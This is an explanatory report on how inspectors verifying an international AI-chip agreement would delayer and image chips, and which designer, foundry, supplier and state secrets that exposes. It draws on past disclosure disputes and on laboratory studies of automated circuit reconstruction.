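# Protecting design and process secrets when inspectors destroy and image chips

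## What inspectors would do to a chip, and whose secrets it holds

Destructive inspection is a proposed way to check compliance with an international agreement that limits advanced AI chips. Inspectors would take finished chips from a factory, strip them one layer at a time, photograph each layer under an electron microscope, and check that the factory made the circuit it had declared. Commercial and academic laboratories already take chips apart this way to study products or look for tampering. Companies that design and manufacture chips object that the photographs would expose valuable secrets, which some governments also regard as a matter of national security.

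Inspectors would need to open chips because paperwork cannot show what a factory put in the silicon. A dishonest producer could attach a serial number and a shipping record to a chip whose circuit the agreement forbids. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who evaluate chip designs and then confirm that a few randomly selected chips match them.

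Paperwork has already failed in this way under US export controls. In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an AI accelerator, a processor built for AI calculations, from the Chinese company Huawei. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) reported that the firm found a processor made by Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), although Huawei had been under a US export ban since 2020. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) wrote to the Commerce Department that a Chinese design firm, Sophgo, had ordered roughly $500 million worth of TSMC's output as if for its own products and then diverted it to Huawei. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, but TSMC suspended shipments to it (Clarke, *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*).

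TSMC could not easily have caught this from its own records. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, noted in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that customers may misstate what their chips can do, that contracts could forbid a manufacturer from analysing a customer's design file, and that performance can be hard to judge even with the file. It responded by presuming that most advanced logic chips are restricted unless the designer or the packaging company meets certain conditions. A further rule in November 2026 narrowed the ways around that presumption, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. These rules make lying harder but still rely heavily on what companies report. Sampling finished chips would provide a check that relies less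 on those reports.

### From package to netlist

Customers buy a chip as a package, which is a protective housing with electrical contacts. The package contains at least one die, a piece of patterned silicon that the manufacturer has cut from a larger disc called a wafer. The transistors are at the bottom of the die, and layers of metal wiring above connect them into a circuit.

The designer specifies every shape on every layer of the chip in a layout file, commonly in the GDSII format, and sends it to a foundry, a company such as TSMC that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. Designers build most of the logic from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits, such as a NAND gate, that are each used many times. A netlist lists the components of the finished circuit and the connections between them but, unlike the layout file, doesn't give their positions.

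Inspectors would reconstruct a chip's design from the chip itself. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on this kind of reverse engineering and set out the usual order of work. The laboratory first removes the package. Acid dissolves the common plastic kind, while an advanced package with several dies under one metal lid may need milling. Analysts then often sacrifice one die by cutting straight down through all its layers. The exposed cross-section shows each layer's material and thickness, which analysts use to work out how to remove the layers on the next sample.

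Inspectors would next delayer the chip, removing its layers one at a time so that each can be imaged. Laboratories do this with chemicals, polishing, plasma or ion beams. They have to keep the surface flat and stop at the right depth, because going too far damages the layer below. A removed layer can't be put back, so a mistake ruins the die. Karadağ and colleagues note that perfect results require several samples of the same chip, so an inspector who asked for only one would be taking a risk.

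After each removal, the laboratory photographs the exposed surface with a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which can resolve individual wires and transistors. Each image covers a tiny area, and Hepp, Ludwig and colleagues (2026), in *CRESS*, put the number of separate images at up to 1,000. Software joins the overlapping images into one mosaic for each layer, then stacks and aligns the mosaics to recover the three-dimensional structure.

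If inspectors have the declared layout file, they can check the images against it for differences. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) assumes a check of this type, in which human analysts work with SEM images, layout data and automated image matching. If inspectors don't have the file, they have to reconstruct the circuit from the images. Software picks out the wires, the vertical connections between layers and the transistors. It recognises standard cells by their appearance, traces the connections and produces a netlist. Analysts can then group the gates into larger blocks and work out what each block does.

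Comparison is easier than reconstruction because the analysts know what should be there. It also checks whether the die matches the declaration, which would normally be the purpose of an inspection. But the designer has to make the layout file available in some form, and that file is cleaner and more complete than any set of photographs. Reconstruction needs nothing from the designer but gives the inspectors a working description of the circuit, so neither method is obviously better for secrecy.

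Karadağ and colleagues report that the preparation and imaging equipment costs millions of dollars, and they found that published research lags well behind current manufacturing. Most of the papers that name a process generation deal with ones introduced between 1999 and 2010. Only four papers cover generations from around 2012 onward, and none covers the newest type of transistor. This gap is in the open academic literature, however, and commercial laboratories do examine recent chips.

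### Four holders of secrets

A die from a foundry holds secrets that belong to several parties.

The most obvious secrets belong to the chip's designer. They include the architecture (which processing units the chip has and how they share the work), the floor plan (where those units sit on the die) and any circuits its engineers drew specially instead of assembling from standard cells. *Scalable IP Mimicry* (2025) treats the netlist of an unprotected chip as revealing the designer's real intellectual property. More than one company may do the design work. Hepp and colleagues list front-end designers, who settle the logic, separately from back-end designers, who turn it into a physical layout.

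The foundry's secrets concern how it makes chips: the dimensions it can achieve, the materials it uses and the sequence of process steps. The cross-section is the sensitive part for the foundry. Hepp and colleagues note that it exposes the process generation, materials and geometry before anyone has looked at the circuit. In June 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made by SMIC, a Chinese foundry. *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* (James, 2026) reports that the teardown put the spacing of the finest wires at 32.5 nanometres and the transistor density 38% behind that of Intel's 18A process. Huawei designed the processor, but these measurements describe SMIC's factory. A rival would still have to work out which process steps produce such wires.

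Suppliers are easier to overlook. A designer may license whole circuit blocks from other firms, and the standard cells come from a library that the foundry or a specialist company may own. Karadağ and colleagues describe how researchers without details of the process first extract the cell library from the images. Many customers of one foundry can use the same library, so images of one customer's die may show cells that also appear in another customer's products.

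The fourth holder is the state, where it treats a manufacturing process as strategic, as Taiwan does. In July 2026 Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected the appeals of two former TSMC employees (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*, 2026), who were sentenced to ten and six years in prison under the National Security Act and other laws (CNA, *台積電洩密案 前工程師陳力銘判10年、陳韋傑6年定讞*, 2026). The same month, prosecutors indicted four other former TSMC employees for allegedly stealing chip technology to transfer it to China. Chen describes the prosecution as the first of its kind (*Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*, 2026). Even if a company chooses to share its own trade secret, it cannot waive a criminal law that the state enforces for its own reasons.

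### Why one party's consent is not enough

Huawei's accelerator shows how these claims overlap. Notebookcheck reported that a teardown of a later model, the Ascend 910C, found a TSMC die packaged with memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, two South Korean manufacturers. If Huawei consented to inspectors delayering such a chip under an agreement, it could let them study its circuit, but it would have no authority to disclose TSMC's transistor dimensions or the contents of the memory dies. Taiwan's government might also object, even if TSMC did not.

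Asking TSMC first would run into the opposite problem. A foundry holds its customer's layout file to make the chip, but the Bureau of Industry and Security observed that the contract may not even allow the foundry to analyse the file. Showing the file to a foreign inspector goes much further than analysing it. So an inspection needs either the agreement of every holder or a law that overrides those who refuse.

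Everyone is more likely to agree to an inspection if it has limits. Managed access means negotiating limits that let inspectors settle a compliance question without seeing unrelated secrets. The term comes from arms control, where a host might cover a piece of equipment or open only some rooms. Under a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), more sensitive data centres could similarly have more automated checks and give foreign inspectors less physical access. For a chip, the parties could negotiate which areas of the die to image, at what resolution, in whose laboratory and on whose computers.

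Controlling what inspectors see is harder on a die than in a building, however. Covering one machine in a building leaves the rest of the room in view, but on a die, the shapes inspectors need to see may be the same ones the designer wants to hide. For instance, anyone who counts the arithmetic units in the images also sees how the designer arranged them.

### Who might end up with the pictures

It also matters whom the secrets need protecting from, since a safeguard that works against one recipient may do little against another.

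The most immediate risk of a leak comes from the inspectors themselves. Anyone competent enough to read a chip could also learn from it, and an engineer who has spent weeks on a set of images will remember some of what was in them. Limiting what inspectors see reduces how much they can remember, which rules about taking files home cannot do.

A state that sends inspectors may also want the technology, and it could press them to pass on what they saw despite any confidentiality agreement they had signed. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, argues that verification must not reveal so many industrial or state secrets that countries find it unacceptable. He expects users of AI chips to worry about spies, and perhaps about inspectors merely being near sensitive information, but notes that states accepted such proximity in nuclear arms control. That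 precedent is only partly encouraging, because it concerns people being near secret things, whereas a full set of layer images is a permanent copy that a government could study for years.

Competitors could also obtain the files through a break-in or a leak, perhaps long after the inspection, so the archive is more of a danger here than the visit. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) reports that prosecutors accuse a former deputy manager of copying 21 confidential documents. An inspection agency with images from every major foundry would be a much richer target than one company's document store, and it would also have insiders who could copy files.

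Competitors can already buy many chips and take them apart, as TechInsights and SemiAnalysis do. For a product on open sale, an inspector's photographs may add little to what a well-funded rival could make for itself. Inspection adds the most exposure for chips that are not yet on the market or never will be, and for the layout file, which buyers don't receive. An inspector checking a factory's declarations would want to see both these chips and the layout file.

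Deleting the files afterwards would help against a later theft, but only if the holders of the secrets could be sure that no copy had survived. It would be safer if the inspectors never had the files. They may need only a yes or no on whether a sampled die matches the declared design, but the usual way of getting that answer produces a detailed record of nearly everything in the die. The question is whether inspectors can get the answer without keeping the images.

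## Disputes on record: what chip firms and governments refuse to disclose

No chip company is publicly known to have faced a treaty inspection that destroys its chips. The nearest evidence comes from disputes over information that a chip company or its home government wanted to keep secret, and only one of those disputes involved taking a chip apart.

### The Huawei teardown

TechInsights, the Canadian firm behind the 2024 Huawei finding, sells chip analyses to subscribers. It did not have Huawei's permission to open the product it had obtained, and did not need it. TechInsights hadn't published the finding when people familiar with the work described it to Bloomberg (2024) and identified the TSMC-made processor as an Ascend 910B. Bicheno (2024), in *TSMC panics after being identified as the maker of new Huawei chip*, relayed a Reuters report that TSMC told the US authorities about the discovery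 after learning of it from TechInsights.

The teardown identified the manufacturer but couldn't show how Huawei had obtained the silicon. An examination of orders pointed to the Chinese design firm Sophgo. TrendForce's *Huawei's Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) cited industry sources who described a wider pattern of Huawei using such firms as proxies. In January 2025 the US government added Sophgo to its Entity List, which restricts exports to the organisations on it (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Treaty inspectors who found a forbidden circuit would probably also need production and sales records to work out who was responsible.

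In August 2025 TechInsights announced that it had completed initial analyses of Huawei's next model, the Ascend 910C, and released them to some subscribers. TechInsights (2025) also mentions a package and die analysis of the 910B from the year before. When a TSMC die was found in the 910C too, Notebookcheck reported TSMC's reply that it was the same die the firm had examined in October 2024, not a newer or more advanced one. TSMC therefore relied on the earlier analysis in its own defence, which shows why a manufacturer might want some record of an inspection to survive, even though deleting the images would protect its secrets better.

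This was close to the worst case for Huawei because the analysis that answered the export-control question was also sold commercially, and Huawei could not control who bought it.

### China's response to TechInsights

On 9 October 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entity List of foreign organisations it considers harmful to Chinese interests. MLex's *China blacklists Canada's TechInsights after Huawei chip teardown reports* (2025) noted that the listing came after TechInsights published its analysis of Huawei's 910C chip.

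The ministry imposed three bans. TechInsights may not take part in imports or exports involving China, or make new investments there. Organisations and individuals in China may not do business or cooperate with it, and in particular may not send it data or sensitive information. The Japanese export-control organisation CISTEC translated the announcement and commented on it in *中国が米国の防衛関連企業やカナダの調査会社(日本子会社含む)等14社を信頼できないエンティティリストに追加* (2025). CISTEC says that earlier listings had mostly used the first two bans, and that the ministry seems to have added the third with TechInsights in mind. The list names ten companies in the TechInsights group, including those in Japan and South Korea.

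A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) accused the listed organisations, as a group, of military cooperation with Taiwan, hostile statements about China and helping foreign governments suppress Chinese companies. The last accusation fits TechInsights best, although the spokesperson didn't say which accusations applied to which organisations. The statement contained no complaint that TechInsights had copied Huawei's circuits or stolen trade secrets.

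This matters for inspections because China's stated objection was to the consequences of the findings. Inspectors could keep every detail of a design secret and still report that a chip came from a forbidden source, so better secrecy would not satisfy a government that objects to that report. A government that had joined an agreement would at least have accepted in advance that inspectors may reach such conclusions. But it's hard to know how much weight to give the ministry's wording. Tom's Hardware pointed out that most of the other names on the list were defence and aerospace companies, and China tightened its controls on rare earth exports at the same time, so the listing was also part of a broader trade conflict.

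The bans didn't stop foreign laboratories from opening Huawei's chips, as SemiAnalysis showed with its teardown of a Huawei phone processor in June 2026. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, gives no date for China revoking the listing. The same bans would hinder a treaty inspection much more, because the inspection agency would need Chinese factories to hand over unreleased chips, perhaps send them abroad, and provide records for comparison. All of this would be illegal if the agency were on the list, so China would have to exempt it.

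### Customer information and the 2021 chip shortage

In September 2021, when car factories were short of chips, the US Commerce Department made a much less intrusive request. It asked producers, intermediaries and buyers to complete a questionnaire about inventories, demand and deliveries by 8 November. Caixin Global (2021) reported that the aim was to find hoarding and measure bottlenecks. Answering was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that the department had "other tools" to make companies provide data, according to Reuters (2021).

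In a question quoted in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Refuses To Disclose Clients' Data to the U.S. Govt*, the U.S. government asked each chip producer for its main types of circuit, the process generations it used, and three years of annual sales by expected end use. The request caused alarm in Taiwan and South Korea, even though it did not cover chip designs. Competition Policy International relayed a warning that a leak of all the requested information would undermine competition and help the chipmakers' customers. Taiwan's government promised to back its companies against any unreasonable demands.

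The chipmakers mainly withheld information about their customers. BNN Bloomberg quoted Samsung as saying that it had disclosed none "due to contractual obligations". TSMC submitted three documents that contained no customer-specific information. Asia Business Daily reported that Samsung also left out its inventory volumes and marked everything it did submit as confidential. An inspector who asked a foundry for a customer's layout file would face the same obstacle Samsung cited, a contractual promise to another company.

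The U.S. Department of Commerce and the chipmakers settled on less detailed figures. Daum's *S. Korean chipmakers submitted data to US, but left out sensitive information* reports that South Korean companies grouped their sales by what the chips were for instead of by customer. The department accepted industry-level information in place of company-specific answers, according to ETNews' *Consider the scope of submissions from overseas companies such as TSMC*. The responses were still useful. The department reported receiving more than 150, including from nearly every major producer, and said that median demand was as much as 17% higher in 2021 than in 2019.

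Grouped figures worked because the department was asking about the whole market. Inspectors would be checking whether a particular die matches its declaration. They could not learn that from an average, and a single dishonest factory would barely change an industry median.

South Korea and the United States had a similar argument in 2023, this time over subsidies. Companies applying for money under the US CHIPS and Science Act had to provide projected production capacity for each type of wafer, expected selling prices and expected yield (Tom's Hardware, *Korean Chipmakers Say CHIPS Act Requirements Unacceptable*). Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work, so it shows how well a factory has mastered its process. South Korea's trade minister criticised the conditions (Sohn, 2023, *South Korea says US Chips Act subsidies have too many requirements*), and two weeks later President Yoon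 Suk Yeol raised them with the US Trade Representative. His office objected to an "excessive level of information provision" (Lee and Blanchard, 2023, *S.Korea, Taiwan chipmakers express concern about US subsidy criteria*).

The 2023 reporting covers what the companies disliked, but it doesn't establish what applicants eventually handed over. It shows that companies are protective of yield and prices, neither of which inspectors could learn from images of a die.

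### Samsung's workplace reports

The longest dispute was over reports from past factory inspections. South Korean law requires outside specialists to inspect working conditions in factories. Workers who had fallen ill after working for Samsung wanted the reports because they had to show that their jobs had caused their diseases. But the reports remained Samsung's property, and workers' representatives couldn't get complete copies. Claims Journal's *Trade Secret Protection Blocks Sick Samsung Workers From Data* (2016) found at least six cases, involving ten workers, in which officials had withheld information because of trade secrets.

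In a letter quoted by the campaign site Mind the Gap, Samsung told regulators that releasing the types and volumes of substances it used would narrow its technological lead. Its concern was what a competitor could infer from them. A foundry has a similar worry about a cross-section of a die, because a skilled reader might reconstruct part of the process from many numbers, even if no single one gives it away.

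Some official bodies agreed with Samsung about the danger. In April 2018 a committee of semiconductor experts under South Korea's trade ministry concluded that readers could infer core technologies from the processes, chemicals and quantities named in the reports, according to Asia Business Daily. A court considering one report accepted that it contained data Samsung had optimised through long research. But the committee may not have been neutral, because it belonged to the ministry whose minister later defended Korean chipmakers against US requests for data. Korea Exposé's *Battle's Not Over for Samsung Leukemia Victims* notes that a member of parliament had already read part of the report in the court case aloud at a public hearing.

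Samsung had another reason to want secrecy, since the reports might support claims that its factories had made people ill. Lim Ja-woon, a lawyer for 15 of the workers, alleged that the company removed any information that might count against it, calling that information a trade secret. Samsung (2016) denied intentionally blocking workers' access to chemical information and said it had given the court and the compensation agency everything they required. None of this evidence shows that a disclosure caused a loss, so the size of the feared harm remains unknown. A factory operator breaking an AI agreement would have an even stronger motive to exaggerate that harm, and inspectors would need someone independent to judge the operator's claims.

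Courts and officials dealt with the dispute in two ways. One was to go through the reports item by item. After the labour ministry decided to release them, Samsung appealed, and an appeals commission withheld five kinds of detail:

- the process that each measurement covered
- the name of the department or process
- what each substance was for
- the amount handled each month
- the location of each work unit

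Banolim, a group that campaigns for the workers, challenged the decision. A trial court upheld it, but in April 2021 the Supreme Court partly sided with Banolim, as Asia Business Daily's *Supreme Court Partially Rules in Favor of Banollim's Lawsuit* reports.

Removing individual items comes closer than averaging to what chip inspectors would need, because it leaves facts about a particular factory. But the withheld details were also ones a worker might need to link an illness to a specific job. Covering parts of a chip image could likewise hide the circuit in question.

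The Supreme Court had taken the other approach in August 2017, in the case of Lee Hee-jin, who had worked in a Samsung display factory. Lower courts had rejected her claim, partly because there were no public records of her working conditions. Claims Journal (2017) reported that the Supreme Court refused to hold this against her, and said that Samsung's refusal to provide the information and the government's poor investigation should count in her favour. The ruling did not require Samsung to disclose the information.

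### The 2-nanometre prosecutions

Taiwan's recent prosecutions show how severely a government may punish the disclosure of process secrets. In August 2025 prosecutors arrested six people, including a former employee of the Japanese chip-equipment maker Tokyo Electron, over the alleged theft of TSMC's trade secrets (Fortune, 2025). The secrets concerned TSMC's 2-nanometre process, its most advanced. The court found that a former TSMC engineer who had moved to Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary collected them through old colleagues. He photographed and copied the material and passed it on (WOKV).

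In April 2026 a court sentenced the former TSMC engineer to ten years in prison, and Taiwan's Supreme Court later upheld the sentence. The Online Citizen's *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer 10 years over leak* (2026) reported that the judges relied on the Trade Secrets Act and the National Security Act, and also convicted several other engineers. The court fined Tokyo Electron NT$150 million (about US$4.8 million) for failing to supervise its staff. The company maintained that no confidential data had leaked, according to Chen's *TSMC 2nm leak case results in NT$150M fine for TEL*.

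Tokyo Electron supplies TSMC and doesn't compete with it as a foundry, but the engineer still received a long sentence. An inspector therefore probably couldn't expect leniency just because the inspection agency makes no chips.

Anyone can pay to learn about the 2-nanometre process from a finished product. TechInsights has published an analysis of Apple's A20 Pro, a phone processor that TSMC makes with that process, and advertises that it reveals the design of the new transistors. The engineer's documents came from inside the company, and outsiders could not lawfully get them, so foundries would probably guard process documents more closely than chips already on sale.

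### Making refusal costly

In its January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumes that most advanced logic chips are restricted. This treatment of missing information is somewhat similar to that of South Korea's Supreme Court in Lee's case. A company can decline to disclose information, but it may lose the sale.

The rule also lets an approved packaging company attest that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, which tells the regulator that the chip is below a threshold without showing the circuit. If the package contains no high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that AI accelerators use, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff. Of all the compromises in these disputes, this attestation comes closest to the yes-or-no answer that inspectors would want. But the regulator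 has to trust the packaging company, and treaty inspectors would want evidence that didn't depend on a company's word.

The November 2026 rule tightened the presumption to different degrees depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, wrote that manufacturers can no longer assume a chip performs as the customer's specifications state, and that TSMC had reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers. The affected chips include phone, television and car chips made with processes about a decade old. The rule took effect on 19 November but may still change, as Morrison Foerster notes that the Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

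The pause shows that presuming the worst also catches designers of ordinary products until they can prove what their chips do. Under an AI agreement, this presumption would give companies a strong reason to cooperate with inspectors. It would be much easier to defend if honest designers could prove their case without handing over the layout file.

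## Laboratory studies: what a delayered chip reveals and what it does not

A delayered die does reveal secrets, as chip companies say, but some take far more work to recover than others. Hepp and colleagues asked specialists how critical an attack would be if it needed only one result, such as a photograph of the die or a netlist. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.91 for an opened package, 0.90 for a photograph of the die, 0.76 for a cross-section, 0.34 for a netlist and 0.07 for a complete understanding of the circuit. Attacks that need little preparation score high, so the scores roughly rank the results by how hard they are to obtain. The scores are only opinions from 19 usable interviews, and the researchers interviewed themselves as well as outsiders.

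### What analysts can measure without reading the circuit

Anyone who opens the package can measure the die. Photographs, sometimes taken after removing the upper layers, also show the floor plan, because memory forms regular blocks that look different from logic. This harms the designer, because a rival only has to recognise the blocks to learn how much of the chip goes to memory and how much to calculation.

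An electron microscope adds finer measurements, which mostly concern the foundry. They include the pitch (the distance from one wire to the next), the height of the standard cells and the area of the memory cell that stores one bit. Together they show how densely the foundry can build. Analysts need well-calibrated images for this but don't have to understand the circuit. SemiAnalysis's figure of 32.5 nanometres for SMIC's finest wires is one such measurement. With a database of known processes, analysts can also identify which process made the die, as Hepp and colleagues point out. Inspectors may want to know this, since the central question in the Huawei case was who had made the silicon.

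A cross-section is the most sensitive view for the foundry. It shows the thickness of the layers and the shape of the transistors, though analysts may need a chemical measurement to identify the materials. Laboratories usually make a cross-section only to learn the layer thicknesses, which they need to plan the delayering. A foundry already knows these thicknesses, so if it delayered the die itself while inspectors watched, they might not need a cross-section.

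Standard-cell layouts take more effort to decode, but only once per library. According to *Hardware Reverse Engineering* (2019), an analyst has to recognise each cell in the library by hand and work out its function, and software can then find every other copy. In *Genetic Algorithm-Assisted Golden-Free Standard Cell Library Extraction from SEM Images*, Zhu, Wilson and colleagues try to automate this manual step for chips whose library is unavailable. A decoded library makes every other die that uses it easier to read, so decoding it harms the foundry's other customers as well as the library's owner.

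### How accurately software reads the layers

Turning shapes into a netlist is harder, because software has to read every wire and transistor correctly. The industry keeps its design rules and cell libraries confidential, which has slowed research on this. To create a large public set of images for testing such software, Wilson, Lu and colleagues, in *REFICS*, generated 800,000 synthetic SEM images from about 10,000 standard cells. The images cover four layers at two process generations, 32/28 and 90 nanometres.

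They scored the software by dividing the area shared by its reading and the true shapes by the total area that either covers, so a perfect reading scores 1. The best program scored between 0.87 and 0.97 when trained and tested on the same layer and process. When they trained it on metal wiring and tested it on the layer that contains the transistor gates, its score fell to 0.06 or lower. At that stage, a thief with images of an unfamiliar chip would have needed labelled examples from a similar one.

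Few real chip images are public. Rothaug, Klix and colleagues (2023), in *A Real-World Metal-Layer SEM Image Dataset with Partial Labels*, released images of two metal layers from a commercial chip made with a 128-nanometre process. Each pixel covers 14.65 nanometres, and the microscope spent three microseconds on each. The same group's *Towards Unsupervised SEM Image Segmentation for IC Layout Extraction* (Paar, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes 648 images and reports error rates well below 1% without any manual labelling. At that resolution, the 648 images cover at most about two square millimetres in total across both layers.

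How the group published its images is also relevant to inspections. It left out images from the edges of the logic area and shuffled the rest, which hides the floor plan and breaks up wires that run from one image to the next. But neighbouring images overlap by 10%, so someone determined might be able to restore the order. Shuffling alone therefore looks like weak protection for a valuable design.

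Software has since become much better at reading unfamiliar chips. In *SAMSEM*, Gehrmann, Ricker and colleagues (2026) adapted a general-purpose image model from Meta to trace metal wires. They used images of 48 metal layers from 14 chips, with structures from about 20 to 200 nanometres. They counted only errors that would change the circuit, such as a false break or two wires wrongly joined, and divided these by the number of wires. On seven chips left out of training, the error rate was 5.53%, against 22.25% for the best earlier method they could reproduce. When they trained the model on all 14 chips, the rate on held-out images was 0.62%.

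Even an error rate of 0.62% would mean about 6,200 errors in a layout with a million wires, and the model does not identify transistors or the vertical connections between layers. People or other software still need to correct the netlist. But training took about 69 hours on a single AI chip and does not need to be repeated for each new target. Gehrmann and colleagues published the trained model, which can run on consumer hardware, though legal restrictions kept them from publishing their images.

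Inspectors who have the design file have an easier task. Maitra, Chakraborty and Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *DEEP-LENS*, tested how well software could spot differences between a chip and its layout. They took a microprocessor from an embedded-system board, etched it down to the gate layer with acid, and captured 1,296 images at 23 nanometres per pixel. The software reached an overlap score of 0.908. They then simulated tampering by adding or deleting shapes in the design images. The software found over 91% of the shapes present only in the chip and over 97% of those present only in the design.

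These results are encouraging for inspections, but the test was narrow. The images cover a square about 156 micrometres wide, less than 0.2% of the die, and the researchers altered pictures of the design, not silicon. They say the method would scale to much newer processes, but they tested only this chip. Missing one added shape in eleven could be serious if a saboteur had changed a single gate. It would matter less if a factory had substituted a completely different AI chip, because thousands of shapes would differ. Inspectors would also need to know how often the software raises false alarms. A separate study has compared chips with their design files at four process generations.

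### From netlist to readable design

A rival who recovers a correct netlist can clone the circuit, which is a serious loss for the designer. To improve or adapt the circuit, the rival must also understand it, and that is difficult from a netlist. Engineers normally work in register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which describes a circuit as stored values and the operations on them. An addition that takes one line of RTL code may be spread over hundreds of unnamed gates in the netlist. Until recently, skilled analysts needed a long time to recover anything like RTL code from those gates.

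AI has made this step much less work. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) describes LOCA, a system that splits a netlist into pieces. Each piece contains all the gates that determine the next value of a group of related registers (the circuit's small stores of data). An AI agent rewrites each piece as compact code. A separate program then either proves that the code behaves identically to the piece or gives the agent a counterexample so that it can try again. Other agents join the pieces together, and the program checks the joined design against the netlist.

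A recovery counted as successful only if the code provably matched the netlist and removed more than 60% of its basic logic operators, so code that merely copied the gates would fail. LOCA succeeded for 17 of 21 combinations of AI model and design, compared with 6 when the model received the whole netlist at once. With a low-cost model, the median cost was below one dollar. The final version handled designs of up to 4,909 gates. An earlier version recovered part of an old Intel processor, with 20,794 gates, in one of two attempts, at a model cost of about $25.

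In *RTLREX*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) recovered readable, equivalent code for all 30 circuits from a 2022 design contest. These circuits were combinational, meaning they store nothing, so their outputs depend only on the current inputs. In another test, their system recognised an exponential function in bfloat16, a number format that AI chips use, from a complete table of inputs and outputs.

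Both systems are far from being able to analyse a modern AI accelerator, which has billions of transistors. They also start from an error-free netlist. If the images had led to a wrong connection in the netlist, LOCA would prove that its code matched the wrong circuit. Karadağ and colleagues note that almost all methods for analysing netlists assume there are no errors, and that nobody has automated the whole process of working out a chip's function from the physical chip.

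However, an AI chip's size may protect it less than it seems to. These chips repeat the same calculating unit many times, so a rival who understood one copy would understand much of the die. The rival could also compare the copies to find mistakes in the images. And a rival may want only one clever block, such as the multiplier design that Hepp and colleagues use as their example of theft by an ordinary buyer.

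Designers can try to make the netlist harder to understand, but rearranging the gates without changing what they do seems to help little. LOCA still succeeded in 35 of 39 attempts against such methods. Locking, which adds gates that give the right results only with a secret key, worked better, and LOCA recovered only the locked circuit. One AI model guessed the correct key in 69 of 120 attempts, but a thief with only images could not tell which guesses were right without a working chip to test them on. Inspectors would probably have other samples from the same batch to use for this, so locking would protect the design better against a later leak than against the inspectors.

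Automation therefore makes leaked images more valuable. Images that once helped only organisations with many skilled analysts could soon help a small company. A thief could also keep images that are too hard to analyse today and try again with better software until the design is obsolete. Companies should judge the risk of keeping an image archive by the tools likely to exist over the next several years.

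A leak of both the images and the layout file would be especially valuable because thieves could use the matched pair to train software to read other dies from the same foundry. Such training requires images with known correct answers, which Karadağ and colleagues say are scarce, partly for legal reasons. Inspectors should therefore avoid storing the images and the layout file together.

### Stored keys and firmware

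Keys and firmware (the built-in software that controls a device) can be easier to get than the netlist. In one case that Hepp and colleagues scored, an attacker needed only unstitched SEM images of an unprotected memory, and a standard laboratory could do the work. Analysts would still have to find the memory and work out how it represents data. This case scored 7.36 out of 10 for severity, the highest of six, whereas copying the multiplier scored 2.17. The scoring puts more weight on harm to the device's users, though Hepp and colleagues acknowledge that the multiplier's designer could suffer significant economic damage.

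Reading keys from a chip's memory harms the chip's owner most, because the keys may protect the owner's data or control what software the chip accepts. It also harms the designer if many chips share a key. Memory encryption and tamper-resistant storage make the keys harder to read. Inspectors could avoid much of the problem by taking dies before anyone loads keys into them, or by not imaging the memory. Neither precaution would slow down a check of the arithmetic circuits.

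### What the images leave out

Much of what makes a chip company successful never appears in the finished die:

- **Process recipes and tool settings.** Images show what the foundry built, but not the temperatures, gases, timings and machine adjustments that produced it.
- **Yield.** Nobody can work this out from a single die.
- **Design source code.** Recovered code may behave identically, but it lacks the engineers' names, comments and reasons. In LOCA's output, the AI model made up the readable names.
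- **Verification suites.** These are the tests that engineers run on a design before manufacture, and the finished circuit does not contain them.
- **Software.** The compilers and drivers that make an AI chip useful run largely on other computers.

Ordinary SEM images can also miss doping, the small amounts of other elements that determine how a region of silicon conducts. Hepp and colleagues describe a known attack that changes only the doping and does not show up in these images, although a technique called passive voltage contrast can reveal it. This limitation protects some of the foundry's secrets, but a dishonest foundry could also use it to hide a change from inspectors.

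These gaps protect foundries more than designers. A rival foundry could measure every wire in a TSMC die and still need years to produce such wires reliably. The engineer convicted in Taiwan took internal documents, which can contain the details that a die does not show. A designer has less left to protect once a rival has the netlist, though a copied AI chip would still need software and a foundry willing to make it.

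### When a rival can already buy the chip

One reply to the secrecy objection is that competitors already dissect each other's products. *CAPTIVE* (2021) reports tests of TechInsights' circuit-analysis software on many commercial memory chips, from makers including Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and Intel. TechInsights also funded work by Yu, Trindade and colleagues on automatically detecting wires and the connections between layers, reported in *A Data-Driven Approach for Automated Integrated Circuit Segmentation* (2022).

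Even if a chip is on open sale, a stolen archive would save a rival the work of preparing and imaging it, which can take weeks to months, according to Gehrmann and colleagues. The archive would also help companies that could not afford that work. This is a good reason to protect the files but a weak reason to refuse the inspection.

Inspection puts secrets at greater risk when rivals cannot buy the chip and image it themselves. Images of an unreleased product would give competitors a head start. That harm mostly disappears once the product is on sale, so inspectors could agree to wait. By then, however, a factory might have made thousands of forbidden chips. Inspecting test wafers is riskier still for the foundry, because they may show a process that is still in development. But exempting test wafers from inspection would also be risky, since a factory could label real production as a test.

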